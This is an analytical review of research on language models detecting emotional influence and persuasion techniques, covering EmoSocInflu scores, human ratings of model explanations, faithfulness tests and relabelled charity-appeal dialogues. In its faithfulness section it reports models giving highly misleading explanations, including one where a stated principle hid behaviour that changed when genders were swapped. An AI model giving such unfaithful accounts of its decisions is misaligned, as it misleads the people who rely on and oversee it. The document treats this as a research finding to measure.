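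3. For each correct technique, a new prompt gives the definition and an example, and adds that the technique's presence has already been confirmed. The model must quote, word for word, the sentences in which it occurs.

In the table, precision, recall and the first F1 column measure how well the model named the techniques. The quoting columns compare the characters in the model's sentences with those in the gold spans, counting only techniques that the model named correctly. The last column combines both steps.

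| Model | Naming precision | Naming recall | Naming F1 | Quoting F1 | Quoting IoU | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.633 | 0.496 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.546 | 0.083 |
| o4-mini | 0.569 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.616 | 0.526 | 0.201 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.496 | 0.336 | 0.382 | 0.631 | 0.541 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.488 | 0.232 | 0.288 | 0.509 | 0.428 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.508 | 0.150 | 0.220 | 0.666 | 0.581 | 0.145 |
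| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.345 | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.552 | 0.461 | 0.042 |

The naming scores are macro-averaged, so F1 is not the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did best at naming. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other four models gave their list before their reasons, so writing the reasons could not have helped them choose.

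All six models had higher precision than recall when naming techniques, so they missed techniques more often than they reported ones that weren't there. GPT-4o was the extreme case among the stronger models. About half of the techniques it named were right, but its recall was only 0.150. When it named a technique correctly, it was the best of the six at finding the sentences where the technique appeared. Claude and Mixtral tended to quote too much, while GPT-4o, Llama and o4-mini tended to quote too little.

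Markiewicz and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly at naming the technique and located it moderately well once they had the name. This is the natural reading of the table, since every model scored higher at quoting than at naming. But the size of the gap is less certain, because the two scores measure different things.

The quoting test used a different set of cases for each model. Claude named 260 techniques correctly, GPT-4o 128 and Mixtral 45, and all four older models found the same technique in the same dialogue only 27 times. GPT-4o may have led on quoting because it named only the obvious cases, where the sentences to quote are also easier to find.

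Quoting whole sentences from a short dialogue can also be easy. In another published example, one person tells another that their father is getting older and that they may regret not making peace with him. The gold span for anticipatory regret is that whole turn, which is nearly two thirds of the three-turn dialogue in English translation. A program that marked the entire dialogue would have an F1 of about 0.78, higher than any model's average. The same program would score about 0.1 on the sculptor's suggested pose. The paper doesn't report how this program would score across the dataset, so it is hard to judge how good 0.666 is.

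The quoting step also depends on knowing which of the techniques the model named are actually present. In ordinary use, nobody has removed the false alarms, so a program would have to ask for supporting sentences for every technique the model named. The prompt would then often be wrong in saying that a technique is present, and the model would probably quote something anyway, though the study didn't test this.

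### A puzzle in the combined scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest combined score, 0.276, although it came third at both naming and quoting. The scores for o3 and o4-mini look too low.

According to the paper, the combined measure uses the quoting score when the model named the technique correctly and zero when it did not. The result should therefore be roughly the share of techniques the model found, multiplied by its quoting score. As a rough check, multiplying the two F1 scores gives 0.24 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4o, 0.15 for Llama and 0.05 for Mixtral, all fairly close to the reported figures. The product is higher than the reported score for o3 (0.33 against 0.083) and o4-mini (0.30 against 0.201).

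Dividing a model's combined F1 by its quoting F1 shows the problem more clearly, because it gives the share of gold labels counted as found in the combined score.

| Model | Naming recall | Share found, implied by the combined score | Correct detections reported | Gold labels implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.44 | 260 | 594 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 165 | 591 |
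| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.22 | 128 | 588 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 45 | 591 |
| o4-mini | 0.50 | 0.33 | not given | |
| o3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | not given | |

The results for each of the four older models imply about 590 gold labels, or roughly two and a half per dialogue. The share of all labels each model found was somewhat higher than its macro-averaged recall, presumably because the model did better on the common techniques.

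The reasoning models' combined scores don't match their recall. If there are 590 labels, o3's combined score corresponds to only about 77 correct detections, whereas a recall of 0.50 would suggest nearly 300. With that many, o3 and o4-mini would each have had a combined score of about 0.31, higher than Claude's.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the reasoning models often failed to return quotations in the required format, and the researchers counted those cases as zero in the combined score but left them out of the quoting score. A calculation mistake could also explain it. Either way, Claude's lead on the combined task is weak evidence that it was the best model for the whole job.

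The table also suggests that the combined score ignores false alarms, meaning techniques that a model wrongly named. The implied totals agree to within about 1% across models. If false alarms counted as zeros, the totals would differ more, because some models raised more false alarms than others. If the score does ignore them, a model that listed all 11 techniques for every dialogue would score very well despite being useless to users.

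### How the selection of dialogues helped the models

The dataset included only dialogues that contained at least one technique from the list and for which at least one model had made a correct prediction before the test began.

The SITT annotators had marked 576 dialogues as appealing to emotions, and 247 passed this filter. Some of the others may have contained only techniques that weren't on the list of 11, but many were probably cases the models missed.

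Claude's results show how much difference the filter could make. In SITT, Claude correctly found about 280 of 1,191 labels for these 11 techniques, or 23%, an estimate based on the scores Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues published. In EmoSocInflu, it found 260 of roughly 590, or 44%. The number of labels it found hardly changed, but the number it missed fell by about two thirds. The psychologists' corrections also changed some labels, so not all of the increase comes from the filter.

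The filter probably used only the four older models, since the paper's list of contributions mentions four models and its detection counts cover the same four. If so, the selection favoured them over o3 and o4-mini, because it kept dialogues the older models got right and dropped any that only a reasoning model would have got right. The reasoning models still did better at naming.

They may have had an advantage of their own, however. Claude's correct detections are almost the same in both papers, technique by technique:

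| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct detections | SITT, estimated from recall | EmoSocInflu |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and anxiety | 92 | 89 |
| Guilt | 66 | 64 |
| Anticipatory regret | 31 | 33 |
| Shame | 25 | 18 |
| Power of the word "love" | 23 | 22 |

The wording of the naming prompt is also nearly identical, so the team seems to have reused Claude's answers from the SITT test. In that test, Claude had to pick the Emotions category first, and it often failed to. The EmoSocInflu paper doesn't mention a category step. If o3 and o4-mini received the list of techniques straight away, they skipped a step that had caused Claude to miss many techniques, and part of their lead would come from the procedure.

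The dialogues are also easier than ordinary conversation because every one contains at least one of the techniques. A model that always answered "fear" would often be right. EmoSocInflu has no conversations without emotional influence, so it can't be used to measure how often these models would detect influence where there is none. That error was common on MentalManip, which does include such conversations.

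### Right about the technique, but where?

A model can also get credit for naming the right technique even if it found that technique in a different place than the annotators did. In one of the paper's examples, Susan threatens Argon, apparently a nanobot she has built, telling him this is his last chance to stop a catastrophe. Argon replies that he is ready to turn the whole city into jelly and that it will end badly for her if she interferes.

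The gold annotation marks Susan's threat as fear and anxiety. Claude and Llama also named fear, so both answers counted as correct. But both models explained their answers by describing Argon threatening Susan. If they also quoted Argon's words, they would have scored zero for the span. The paper doesn't show which sentences they quoted.

Most readers would say that the characters are trying to frighten each other, and Argon's threat is surely the more alarming. The gold annotation omits it, which looks like an oversight, even though a psychologist had checked the dialogue for missing spans. Some of the models' apparent quoting errors may therefore be labeling errors.

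The example also shows that a score for naming leaves out which speaker was applying the pressure. A reader would need to know that to tell whether Susan was under pressure. EmoSocInflu doesn't ask the models to identify the speaker, although a correct quotation would usually make it clear who it was.

Repeated human annotation would show how often such disagreements arise. Two annotators marked each dialogue, but the paper doesn't report how closely their spans matched. Only one psychologist then reviewed each dialogue, so agreement between the experts can't be measured either. The psychologists also started from existing marks, which may have made them more likely to accept a doubtful span than if they had started from unmarked text.

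Without that figure, nobody can say whether a quoting F1 of 0.63 is close to what a second psychologist would achieve or well below it. Related work gives some reason to expect disagreement. The IMPACTeen annotators recruited by Szczęsny and colleagues often chose quite different techniques for the same text, and annotators who must also choose the sentences can disagree about those too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz and colleagues reported that experts agreed more than non-experts, both with each other and with their own earlier answers. Psychologists were a sensible choice for the final review, but having two of them review even 50 of the same dialogues would have provided a human benchmark for the models' scores.

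### Other languages and newer models

All the EmoSocInflu dialogues are in Polish. The researchers showed a small translated sample to a native English speaker and noticed no major differences in how the techniques came across. They think the dialogues would probably work in English, but emotional pressure depends partly on culture, and they didn't test the models on a translation.

The team also used the models without any further training. The dataset has 238 dialogues and 11 techniques, several of them rare, and the team considered it too small to train an encoder for comparison. The four older models together correctly detected cognitive exhaustion only six times and taking advantage of a bad mood only six times, while fear and guilt accounted for 60% of all their correct detections. The results therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about fear and guilt, but very little about the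 rarest techniques.

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appear to be no published EmoSocInflu scores for later models. The nearest comparison is a July 2026 study of persuasion in Slavic languages by Piskorski and colleagues, who asked five models to identify six broad persuasion strategies in single sentences, from instructions alone. Scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.40. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, did best, particularly in Bulgarian and Polish. It came out in March 2025, a month before o3, so the study's best result does not come from a newer model.

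DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, is the most recent model with results on closely related data. On IMPACTeen, it did much better with labelled examples in its prompt. The EmoSocInflu naming prompt included no labelled dialogues, so a test of current models would ideally run the prompt with and without them. The test would also need the dialogues that the filter removed.

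## Judging explanations by human preference: the EmoSocInflu explanation study

The prompt that asked the four older models to name techniques in the EmoSocInflu dialogues also asked them to explain their answers. In their paper's second study, Markiewicz and colleagues had people compare these explanations, and the readers clearly preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The reasons for this preference are less clear, and the study couldn't test whether an explanation described how the model had reached its answer.

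### Scoring the explanations and choosing between them

Each pair in the study contains explanations of the same technique in the same dialogue, written by two models that had both named the technique correctly. If three models had named it correctly, their explanations formed three pairs, and if four had, they formed six. This produced 317 pairs from 118 dialogues. Fear accounted for 122 of them and guilt for 79, so the researchers randomly removed pairs until no technique had more than 30.

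That left 154 pairs. Fear, guilt, anticipatory regret and the power of the word "love" have 30 each, shame has 16, and five other techniques share the remaining 18. None of the pairs cover taking advantage of a bad mood, because no two models had found the same case of it. The researchers left out the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reduce the amount of annotation, so all the explanations come from models released in 2024.

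Four raters, two of them management graduates and two lawyers, read each dialogue with its pair of explanations. They scored each explanation from 1 ("to a very low degree") to 5 ("to a very high degree") on four criteria. The researchers' definitions were fuller than the wording the raters saw:

| Criterion | What the researchers meant | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | The explanation is easy to understand | How comprehensible it is |
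| Completeness | It gives enough relevant information to be meaningful | How complete it is |
| Cognitive coherence | It makes sense to readers and fits what they know or expect | How logically coherent it is |
| Soundness | It stays faithful to how the model works | How sound or credible it is |

The raters then chose the first explanation, the second, "both equally" or "neither". The four raters each judged all 154 pairs, which gave 616 judgements. The researchers discarded the 31 "neither" answers and treated the other 585 as matches between two models.

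### How Elo ratings work

To turn these matches into a ranking, Markiewicz and colleagues used the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Every model starts with a rating of 1200. Before a match between models A and B, their ratings give A an expected score:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by 32 × (actual score − expected score), where the actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

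When two models rated 1200 meet, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. In a rematch, the model rated 1216 has an expected score of about 0.55, so a second win earns it only 14.5 points. If the other model wins the rematch instead, it gains 17.5 points because it had the lower rating, which brings it to 1201.5 and its opponent to 1198.5.

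Each model has now won once, but the more recent winner is ahead. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that Elo gives newer comparisons more weight than older ones. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but an explanation doesn't change between raters. Markiewicz and colleagues therefore shuffled the 585 matches 100 times, calculated the ratings for each order and averaged them.

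*Elo Uncovered* (2023) tests the same remedy on ratings of language models. Shuffling reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), some models' ranks could still be unstable after many reshuffles.

A Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single strength, and, as in Elo, the probability of a win depends on the difference between two strengths. But instead of adjusting the ratings after every match, it finds the strengths that best fit all the results together, so the order of the matches makes no difference and shuffling is unnecessary. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by people's votes on scientific answers, does this by fitting a logistic regression to all the comparisons. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each tie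 as half a win for both sides.

### Who won

Markiewicz and colleagues published the wins, losses and ties for every pairing, which is enough to fit a Bradley–Terry model. The last column of the table gives the fitted ratings, with ties counted as half wins and the average set to 1200.

| Model | Share of all 616 votes | Wins / comparisons | Share won | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
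| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 223 / 347 | 64% | 1342 | 1337 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.7% | 109 / 324 | 34% | 1182 | 1187 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 81 / 279 | 29% | 1178 | 1176 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.1% | 50 / 220 | 23% | 1097 | 1100 |

The two methods give almost the same ratings, so the choice of Elo did no harm here.

The vote shares the paper also reports are misleading because they depend on how many pairs each model appeared in. Claude's share was only 36.2%, but it won 64% of the comparisons that included its explanations, lost 18% and tied 18%. Mixtral and GPT-4o named fewer techniques correctly, which put them in fewer pairs and so lowered their vote shares.

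Claude's lead is probably real, since it won at least two and a half times as often as it lost against each of the other models. The order of Llama and GPT-4o, which rank next, is much less certain. Llama's Elo rating is four points higher, but in direct comparisons GPT-4o won 39 times, lost 36 and tied 27. Llama ranks higher only because it did slightly better against Claude and Mixtral.

The paper gives Claude's rating as 1342 ± 38. The ± 38 comes from the 100 shuffles, so it reflects the order of the matches, not how much the rating might change with other dialogues or raters. *SciArena* estimates that uncertainty by bootstrapping: drawing random samples from the votes and recalculating the ratings each time. For this study, the bootstrap would have to sample pairs of explanations and keep all four people's opinions of each pair together, because those opinions are not independent.

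The ratings for single techniques need more caution. Claude did best on fear, with 1428 points from 114 matches, and led on guilt with 1309. On shame, however, Mixtral, which came last overall, had 1284 points to Claude's 1283. Readers preferred Llama's explanation of cognitive exhaustion 100% of the time, but that result comes from four people judging a single pair. Those four wins raised Llama's rating only to 1256, below Claude's rating on guilt. Ratings based on a few matches can't move far from 1200, so comparing them across techniques makes little sense.

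### Which qualities went with a preference

To find out what readers valued, Markiewicz and colleagues devised a measure they call importance. They took the 463 judgements in which a rater preferred one explanation. A criterion's importance is the share of these judgements in which the same rater had given the preferred explanation a higher score on that criterion.

In one published example, a doctor tries to calm someone who is holding a knife, partly by saying "I can love you". Both explanations identify this as the power of the word "love". The rater's scores were:

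| Criterion | Preferred explanation | Other explanation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Cognitive coherence | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Soundness | 2 | 2 | 0 |

This example is unusual, because across the study completeness had an importance of 0.812, soundness 0.743, coherence 0.585 and comprehensibility 0.538.

The measure counts a tie as a zero, as in the last row of the example, where the two explanations tied on soundness. This is a problem because a tie is no evidence for or against a criterion's importance. Suppose the two explanations tie on comprehensibility in 50 of 100 judgements, and the preferred one scores higher in the other 50. Comprehensibility would then match the preference every time there was a difference, but its importance would be only 0.5. A criterion that never tied and matched the preference half the time, as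 expected by chance, would also score 0.5.

The figure of 0.538 for comprehensibility could therefore mean that the scores tied in 46% of judgements and matched the preference in all the rest, or that they never tied and were barely better than chance at matching it. The result for completeness is easier to interpret, because at most 19% of judgements were ties, and when the scores differed, the preferred explanation had the higher one at least 81% of the time. The individual ratings are public, so researchers could count the ties for the other criteria to find out which reading is right.

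The average scores suggest that ties were common on comprehensibility. Claude averaged 3.71 across all criteria, and its lead over the other models varied by criterion:

| Criterion | Importance | Claude's lead over GPT-4o | Claude's lead over Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.812 | 0.55 | 1.03 |
| Soundness | 0.743 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Cognitive coherence | 0.585 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.538 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

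The explanations from GPT-4o, Llama and Mixtral didn't differ significantly in coherence or comprehensibility. Markiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that these two criteria might have mattered more if the explanations had differed more on them.

The study's conclusion attributes the preference for Claude mainly to explanations that were more understandable, complete and coherent. This does not fit the results well, because comprehensibility and coherence had the lowest importance. The conclusion also leaves out soundness, which came second.

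The measure also can't show that completeness caused the preference. Each rater scored both explanations and then chose between them, so someone who had already picked a favourite may have given it higher scores. A better test would have one group score the explanations and another group choose between them.

The researchers ruled out length as a cause of the preferences, since the two had no significant correlation (r = 0.075). Length was a plausible cause because Claude wrote the longest explanations, averaging 312 characters against 256 for Mixtral, and readers often mistake length for thoroughness. Reading difficulty did not correlate significantly with preference either.

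### How far the raters agreed

Markiewicz and colleagues measured agreement on the 1-to-5 scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations rather than from chance or differences between raters.

If the explanations' true quality varies with a variance of 1 and the raters' inconsistency adds another 1, one rater's scores have an ICC of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging four raters cuts the variance from inconsistency to a quarter, so the ICC of the averages is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the explanations are nearly equal in quality, with a variance of only 0.1, the ICC of the four-rater averages falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or about 0.29. A low ICC can mean either that the raters were inconsistent or that the explanations differed little in quality.

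The paper reports ICCs for the average of four raters. The last column works back from these to the ICC for one rater.

| Criterion | ICC, average of four | 95% confidence interval | ICC, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Soundness | 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Cognitive coherence | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.54 | 0.11 |

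The criteria come in the same order as they did for importance, probably not by coincidence. When explanations differed noticeably on a criterion, raters tended to agree about the difference, and their scores were more likely to match their preferences than when the explanations were nearly alike and the scores were mostly noise. The ranking by importance may therefore reflect differences among these four models as much as what readers want from an explanation.

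The raters agreed modestly on which explanation they preferred, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35. All four gave the same answer for 32% of the pairs, and at least three did for 67%. Some of the disagreements are mild, since one rater may choose "both equally" where another has a slight preference. Even so, Claude's lead is an average over raters who often disagreed.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026), a position paper on explanations that models write for their own answers, argues that evaluators should expect such variation, because people explain the same ambiguous case in different ways. It also objects that many evaluations ignore the rater's expertise. For example, a patient may find a diagnosis convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. The EmoSocInflu raters had studied social influence, but none was a psychologist.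 The psychologists who corrected the labels in the first study might have been quicker to notice an explanation that misapplied a definition.

### What the soundness score measured

As the first table shows, Markiewicz and colleagues define soundness as faithfulness to how the model works. But the raters judged whether an explanation was "sound/credible", which is plausibility, or whether it convinces a reader. Later in the paper, the researchers describe a sound explanation as one that is plausible and doesn't rely on unsupported inferences.

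The raters could not have judged faithfulness anyway, because they saw only the dialogue and the explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) is more careful about this. In its study, three graduate students rated 80 explanations and were told to ignore the model's internal reasoning. The paper notes that faithfulness depends on internal signals that annotators can't see.

A high soundness score would establish little, as the argument between Susan and the nanobot Argon shows. Llama and Claude both cited Argon's threat, although the gold annotation marks Susan's. Their explanations are still credible because Argon does threaten her. The instructions don't mention showing raters the gold span, so the raters may have had no reason to mark either explanation down.

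The two models may well have relied on Argon's words when they chose "fear". In that case, their explanations would be plausible and faithful but would still differ from the annotators' view of where the technique occurs. A model might also choose "fear" because of Susan's threat and then cite Argon's in its explanation because it is more dramatic. The raters would see the same text in both cases.

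Completeness ratings have a similar limitation. Raters could judge whether an explanation covered the cues they had noticed in the dialogue, but not whether it covered the cues the model had used.

### Explanations of wrong answers

The study included only explanations of techniques that the models had identified correctly. In ordinary use, people would also read explanations of false alarms, probably many of them, given the models' low precision.

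An explanation of a false alarm can be just as convincing. *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of propaganda labels with explanations, includes a sentence quoting a speaker who recalls asking people for a half-billion-dollar bond. Annotators had labelled the sentence as not propagandistic, but Llama 3.1 8B labelled it as propaganda. Its explanation was that a personal anecdote is probably meant to persuade. In the reference explanation, the speaker is merely reporting an experience. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to doubt it.

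Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several other studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when people also read a model's argument for or against the answer. People are supposed to be good at common sense, so they may be even easier to sway on an unfamiliar label such as "positive cognitive state".

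The instructions also told the EmoSocInflu raters that each text used influence techniques and that both explanations gave reasons for assigning a technique, so they had little opportunity to object that the technique was absent. Having them rate some explanations of wrongly identified techniques, without telling them which these were, would have shown whether soundness scores fall when the answer is wrong. This would have taken fairly little extra work, since the prompt had asked the models to explain every technique they named.

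### Other studies with human raters

*PropXplain* gave OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, the correct label for each text and asked it to explain why the text was or wasn't propagandistic. Three evaluators then rated every explanation in the test sets, which contain 1,326 Arabic texts and 922 English ones.

| Average rating out of 5 | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.35 | 4.72 |
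| Clarity | 4.49 | 4.76 |
| Plausibility | 4.42 | 4.71 |
| Informativeness | 4.26 | 4.71 |

These ratings are much higher than Claude's 3.71 in EmoSocInflu, but the tasks differ. The explanations in *PropXplain* justify a yes-or-no label, whereas those in EmoSocInflu had to connect a particular technique to a few lines of dialogue. The faithfulness rating is also odd, because o1 was given the label and made no decision that its explanation could reflect. The evaluators could judge only whether the explanation fitted the text and the label.

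The evaluators' agreement scores were 0.89 to 0.95, but this index can be high simply because everyone gives high marks. It compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance possible, which is 4 on a five-point scale. If every evaluator chose 4 or 5 at random, the variance would be about 0.25 and the index about 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94, while the ICC of the same ratings would be close to 0. The two studies' agreement figures therefore can't be compared.

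Kmainasi and colleagues later used the same method to write explanations for a larger English collection, but didn't repeat the human ratings, to save money. They use BERTScore to measure how closely a new model's explanations match o1's in meaning. This is quick, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful, and a good explanation may score low if it points to a different cue than o1's.

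Unlike the other two studies, *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's explanations with those of human experts. The explanations concerned rumours on social media and whether people's replies supported or denied them. Six annotators rated explanations for ten rumours and a sample of the replies.

| Average rating out of 5 | ChatGPT | Human experts |
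|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 3.76 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Soundness | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Informativeness | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 3.67 |

Annotators rated ChatGPT's explanations noticeably more persuasive than the experts', but almost equally sound. The sample is small, and the paper doesn't report how well the annotators agreed. Still, if they were responding only to the quality of the reasoning, ChatGPT should have had a similar lead on both scores. Yang and colleagues also found that ChatGPT sometimes misread a reply that asked for evidence as support for the rumour, and then fluently justified that reading. EmoSocInflu had no human-written explanations, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred Claude's to a psychologist's.

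### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use another language model to judge explanations. This works better for some criteria than for others.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three LLM judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges and the people gave similar ratings on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, which the people found the hardest criterion to rate. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, more than the people did.

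*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar difference when five LLM judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. Agreement between the models and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on the quality of the answer, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. LLM judges would therefore probably do better in EmoSocInflu on completeness than on comprehensibility, where the human raters barely agreed.

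The evidence is weaker for expert material. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested LLM judges against a legal expert on passages chosen to explain court decisions. Most LLM judges reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 when given examples of the expert's opinions. But the test covered only 30 documents, and the LLM judges often gave inconsistent answers about the same document.

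LLM judges also have biases. Yang and colleagues decided against using ChatGPT as a judge because it might favour its own explanations. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that explanations shifted the plausibility ratings given by both language models and people. A model that judges a false alarm may therefore be persuaded by the same argument as a human reader. A model that reads only the finished text is also no better than a person at judging whether the text is faithful.

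### Testing faithfulness

Testing faithfulness means changing the input and checking how the model's answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions them. In the Dana and Tom example, a researcher could remove the two days off work from Dana's remark. If the model no longer labelled the remark as guilt, a faithful explanation of the original label should have mentioned the days off.

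Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a different test, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar cases:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset whose profile differs in one or two details.
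3. Five other models predict what the first model will say about this patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the researchers compare the two sets of predictions.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

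If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. An explanation that makes every prediction correct scores 100%, and one that makes the predictions worse gets a negative score.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This small difference suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its decision that an outside observer couldn't supply.

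The results of Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have at least some self-knowledge, which is evidence against the strongest sceptical position. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to how it made the decision, and so is unlikely to be introspecting. Many explanations could still be unfaithful. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, between 5% and 15% were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them.

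One such explanation came from GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma, it let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation is plausible, and a human rater who saw only the first case would probably have given it a high soundness score.

NSG also varied widely by topic. It was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Deciding whether Dana is making Tom feel guilty may be closer to judging a moral dilemma, although nobody appears to have run this test on influence techniques.

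Such a test would be possible, since naming a technique is a classification task like the ones Mayne and colleagues used. Finding the similar cases would be the difficult part. Patients' records differ in clearly defined values, such as age or blood pressure, but a researcher would have to rewrite a dialogue by hand or use a model to do it. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that edited text can make a model behave strangely, that even a missing comma can change its answer, and that models may give different answers to the same input. A fair test would therefore repeat each question several times and include edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing Saturday to Sunday, to measure how often the label changes for no good reason.

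## Labelling large collections by model: charity appeals and chatbot replies

Film scripts have no real outcomes, so researchers can't use them to study whether a technique worked. That requires many conversations with a recorded result and a label for every turn. Language models have made the labelling cheap, and researchers have used them to relabel a collection of charity appeals and to audit what chatbots write to users.

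### Charity appeals with a recorded result

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired crowdworkers and asked one of each pair, chosen at random, to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips on strategies. The other person knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they would give. The dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 dialogues, and in 545 of them (54%) the person being persuaded gave something.

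Recording the donation separately was a good idea, because people often broke the promises they made in the chat. In the dialogues the team annotated, 88 of the 236 people who agreed to donate gave nothing. A detector given only the transcript would label all 88 as persuaded.

The team annotated 300 dialogues sentence by sentence, using ten strategies:

| Strategy | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
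| Credibility appeal | 779 | Saying that the charity is highly rated |
| Donation information | 362 | Explaining that the money comes out of the task payment |
| Logical appeal | 325 | Arguing that the donation could help many children |
| Emotion appeal | 237 | Describing the daily threat of violence in Syria |
| Task-related inquiry | 180 | Asking what the person thinks of the charity |
| Source-related inquiry | 167 | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" |
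| Personal-related inquiry | 151 | "Do you have kids?" |
| Self-modelling | 150 | "I will match your donation." |
| Foot-in-the-door | 134 | Saying that even a small amount helps a lot |
| Personal story | 91 | Swapping birthday presents for charity donations |

The other 1,737 sentences were greetings, thanks and similar talk. The SITT catalogue has a separate label, "even a penny will help", for the table's example of foot-in-the-door, so counts of foot-in-the-door from the two datasets aren't comparable.

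Four research assistants developed the scheme on ten conversations and then practised on five more. They reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 for every category, which is high for this kind of work. But the figure comes from very few conversations, because each assistant labelled the remaining dialogues alone. At the average rate, five dialogues would contain only one or two sentences telling a personal story.

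Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on these labels. It classified 74.8% of sentences correctly, with a macro F1 of 0.60. They report that always choosing the most common label would be right 18.1% of the time, but that figure is the share of credibility appeals. Always choosing "no strategy" would be right 40% of the time.

The team also tested which strategies were associated with donating. Only donation information had a significant association, but the team points out that people who had already decided to give may have asked how to do it, in which case the decision led to the use of the strategy.

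### Three models relabel the dialogues

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (April 2026), Petrova, Sokol and State published labels for all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns. Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4, three open models released between late 2024 and mid-2025, labelled the turns independently. Each model read a turn along with up to five earlier turns and the definitions of 41 strategies in 11 categories. It chose a category and then one strategy within it, or a label such as "greeting" if the turn wasn't persuasive.

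| Decision | Kappa between pairs of models | All three models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or ordinary conversation | 0.66 to 0.75 | not given |
| Which category | 0.44 to 0.62 | 47.5% of turns |
| Which strategy | 0.38 to 0.54 | 34.1% of turns |

These labels were difficult to compare with the 2019 ones because the schemes differ so much. Petrova and colleagues reduced both schemes to three groups (appeals, questions and everything else) and found a kappa of 0.51 even on this much simpler task.

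They also showed an expert 100 turns with the model's label attached, and the expert accepted 84 of the labels. This is a weaker test than having the expert label the turns without seeing the model's labels, because an expert may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen. For example, one persuader wrote, "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" The model labelled this guilt induction, and most experts would probably accept that, but they might equally have accepted "emotional appeal" or "moral appeal".

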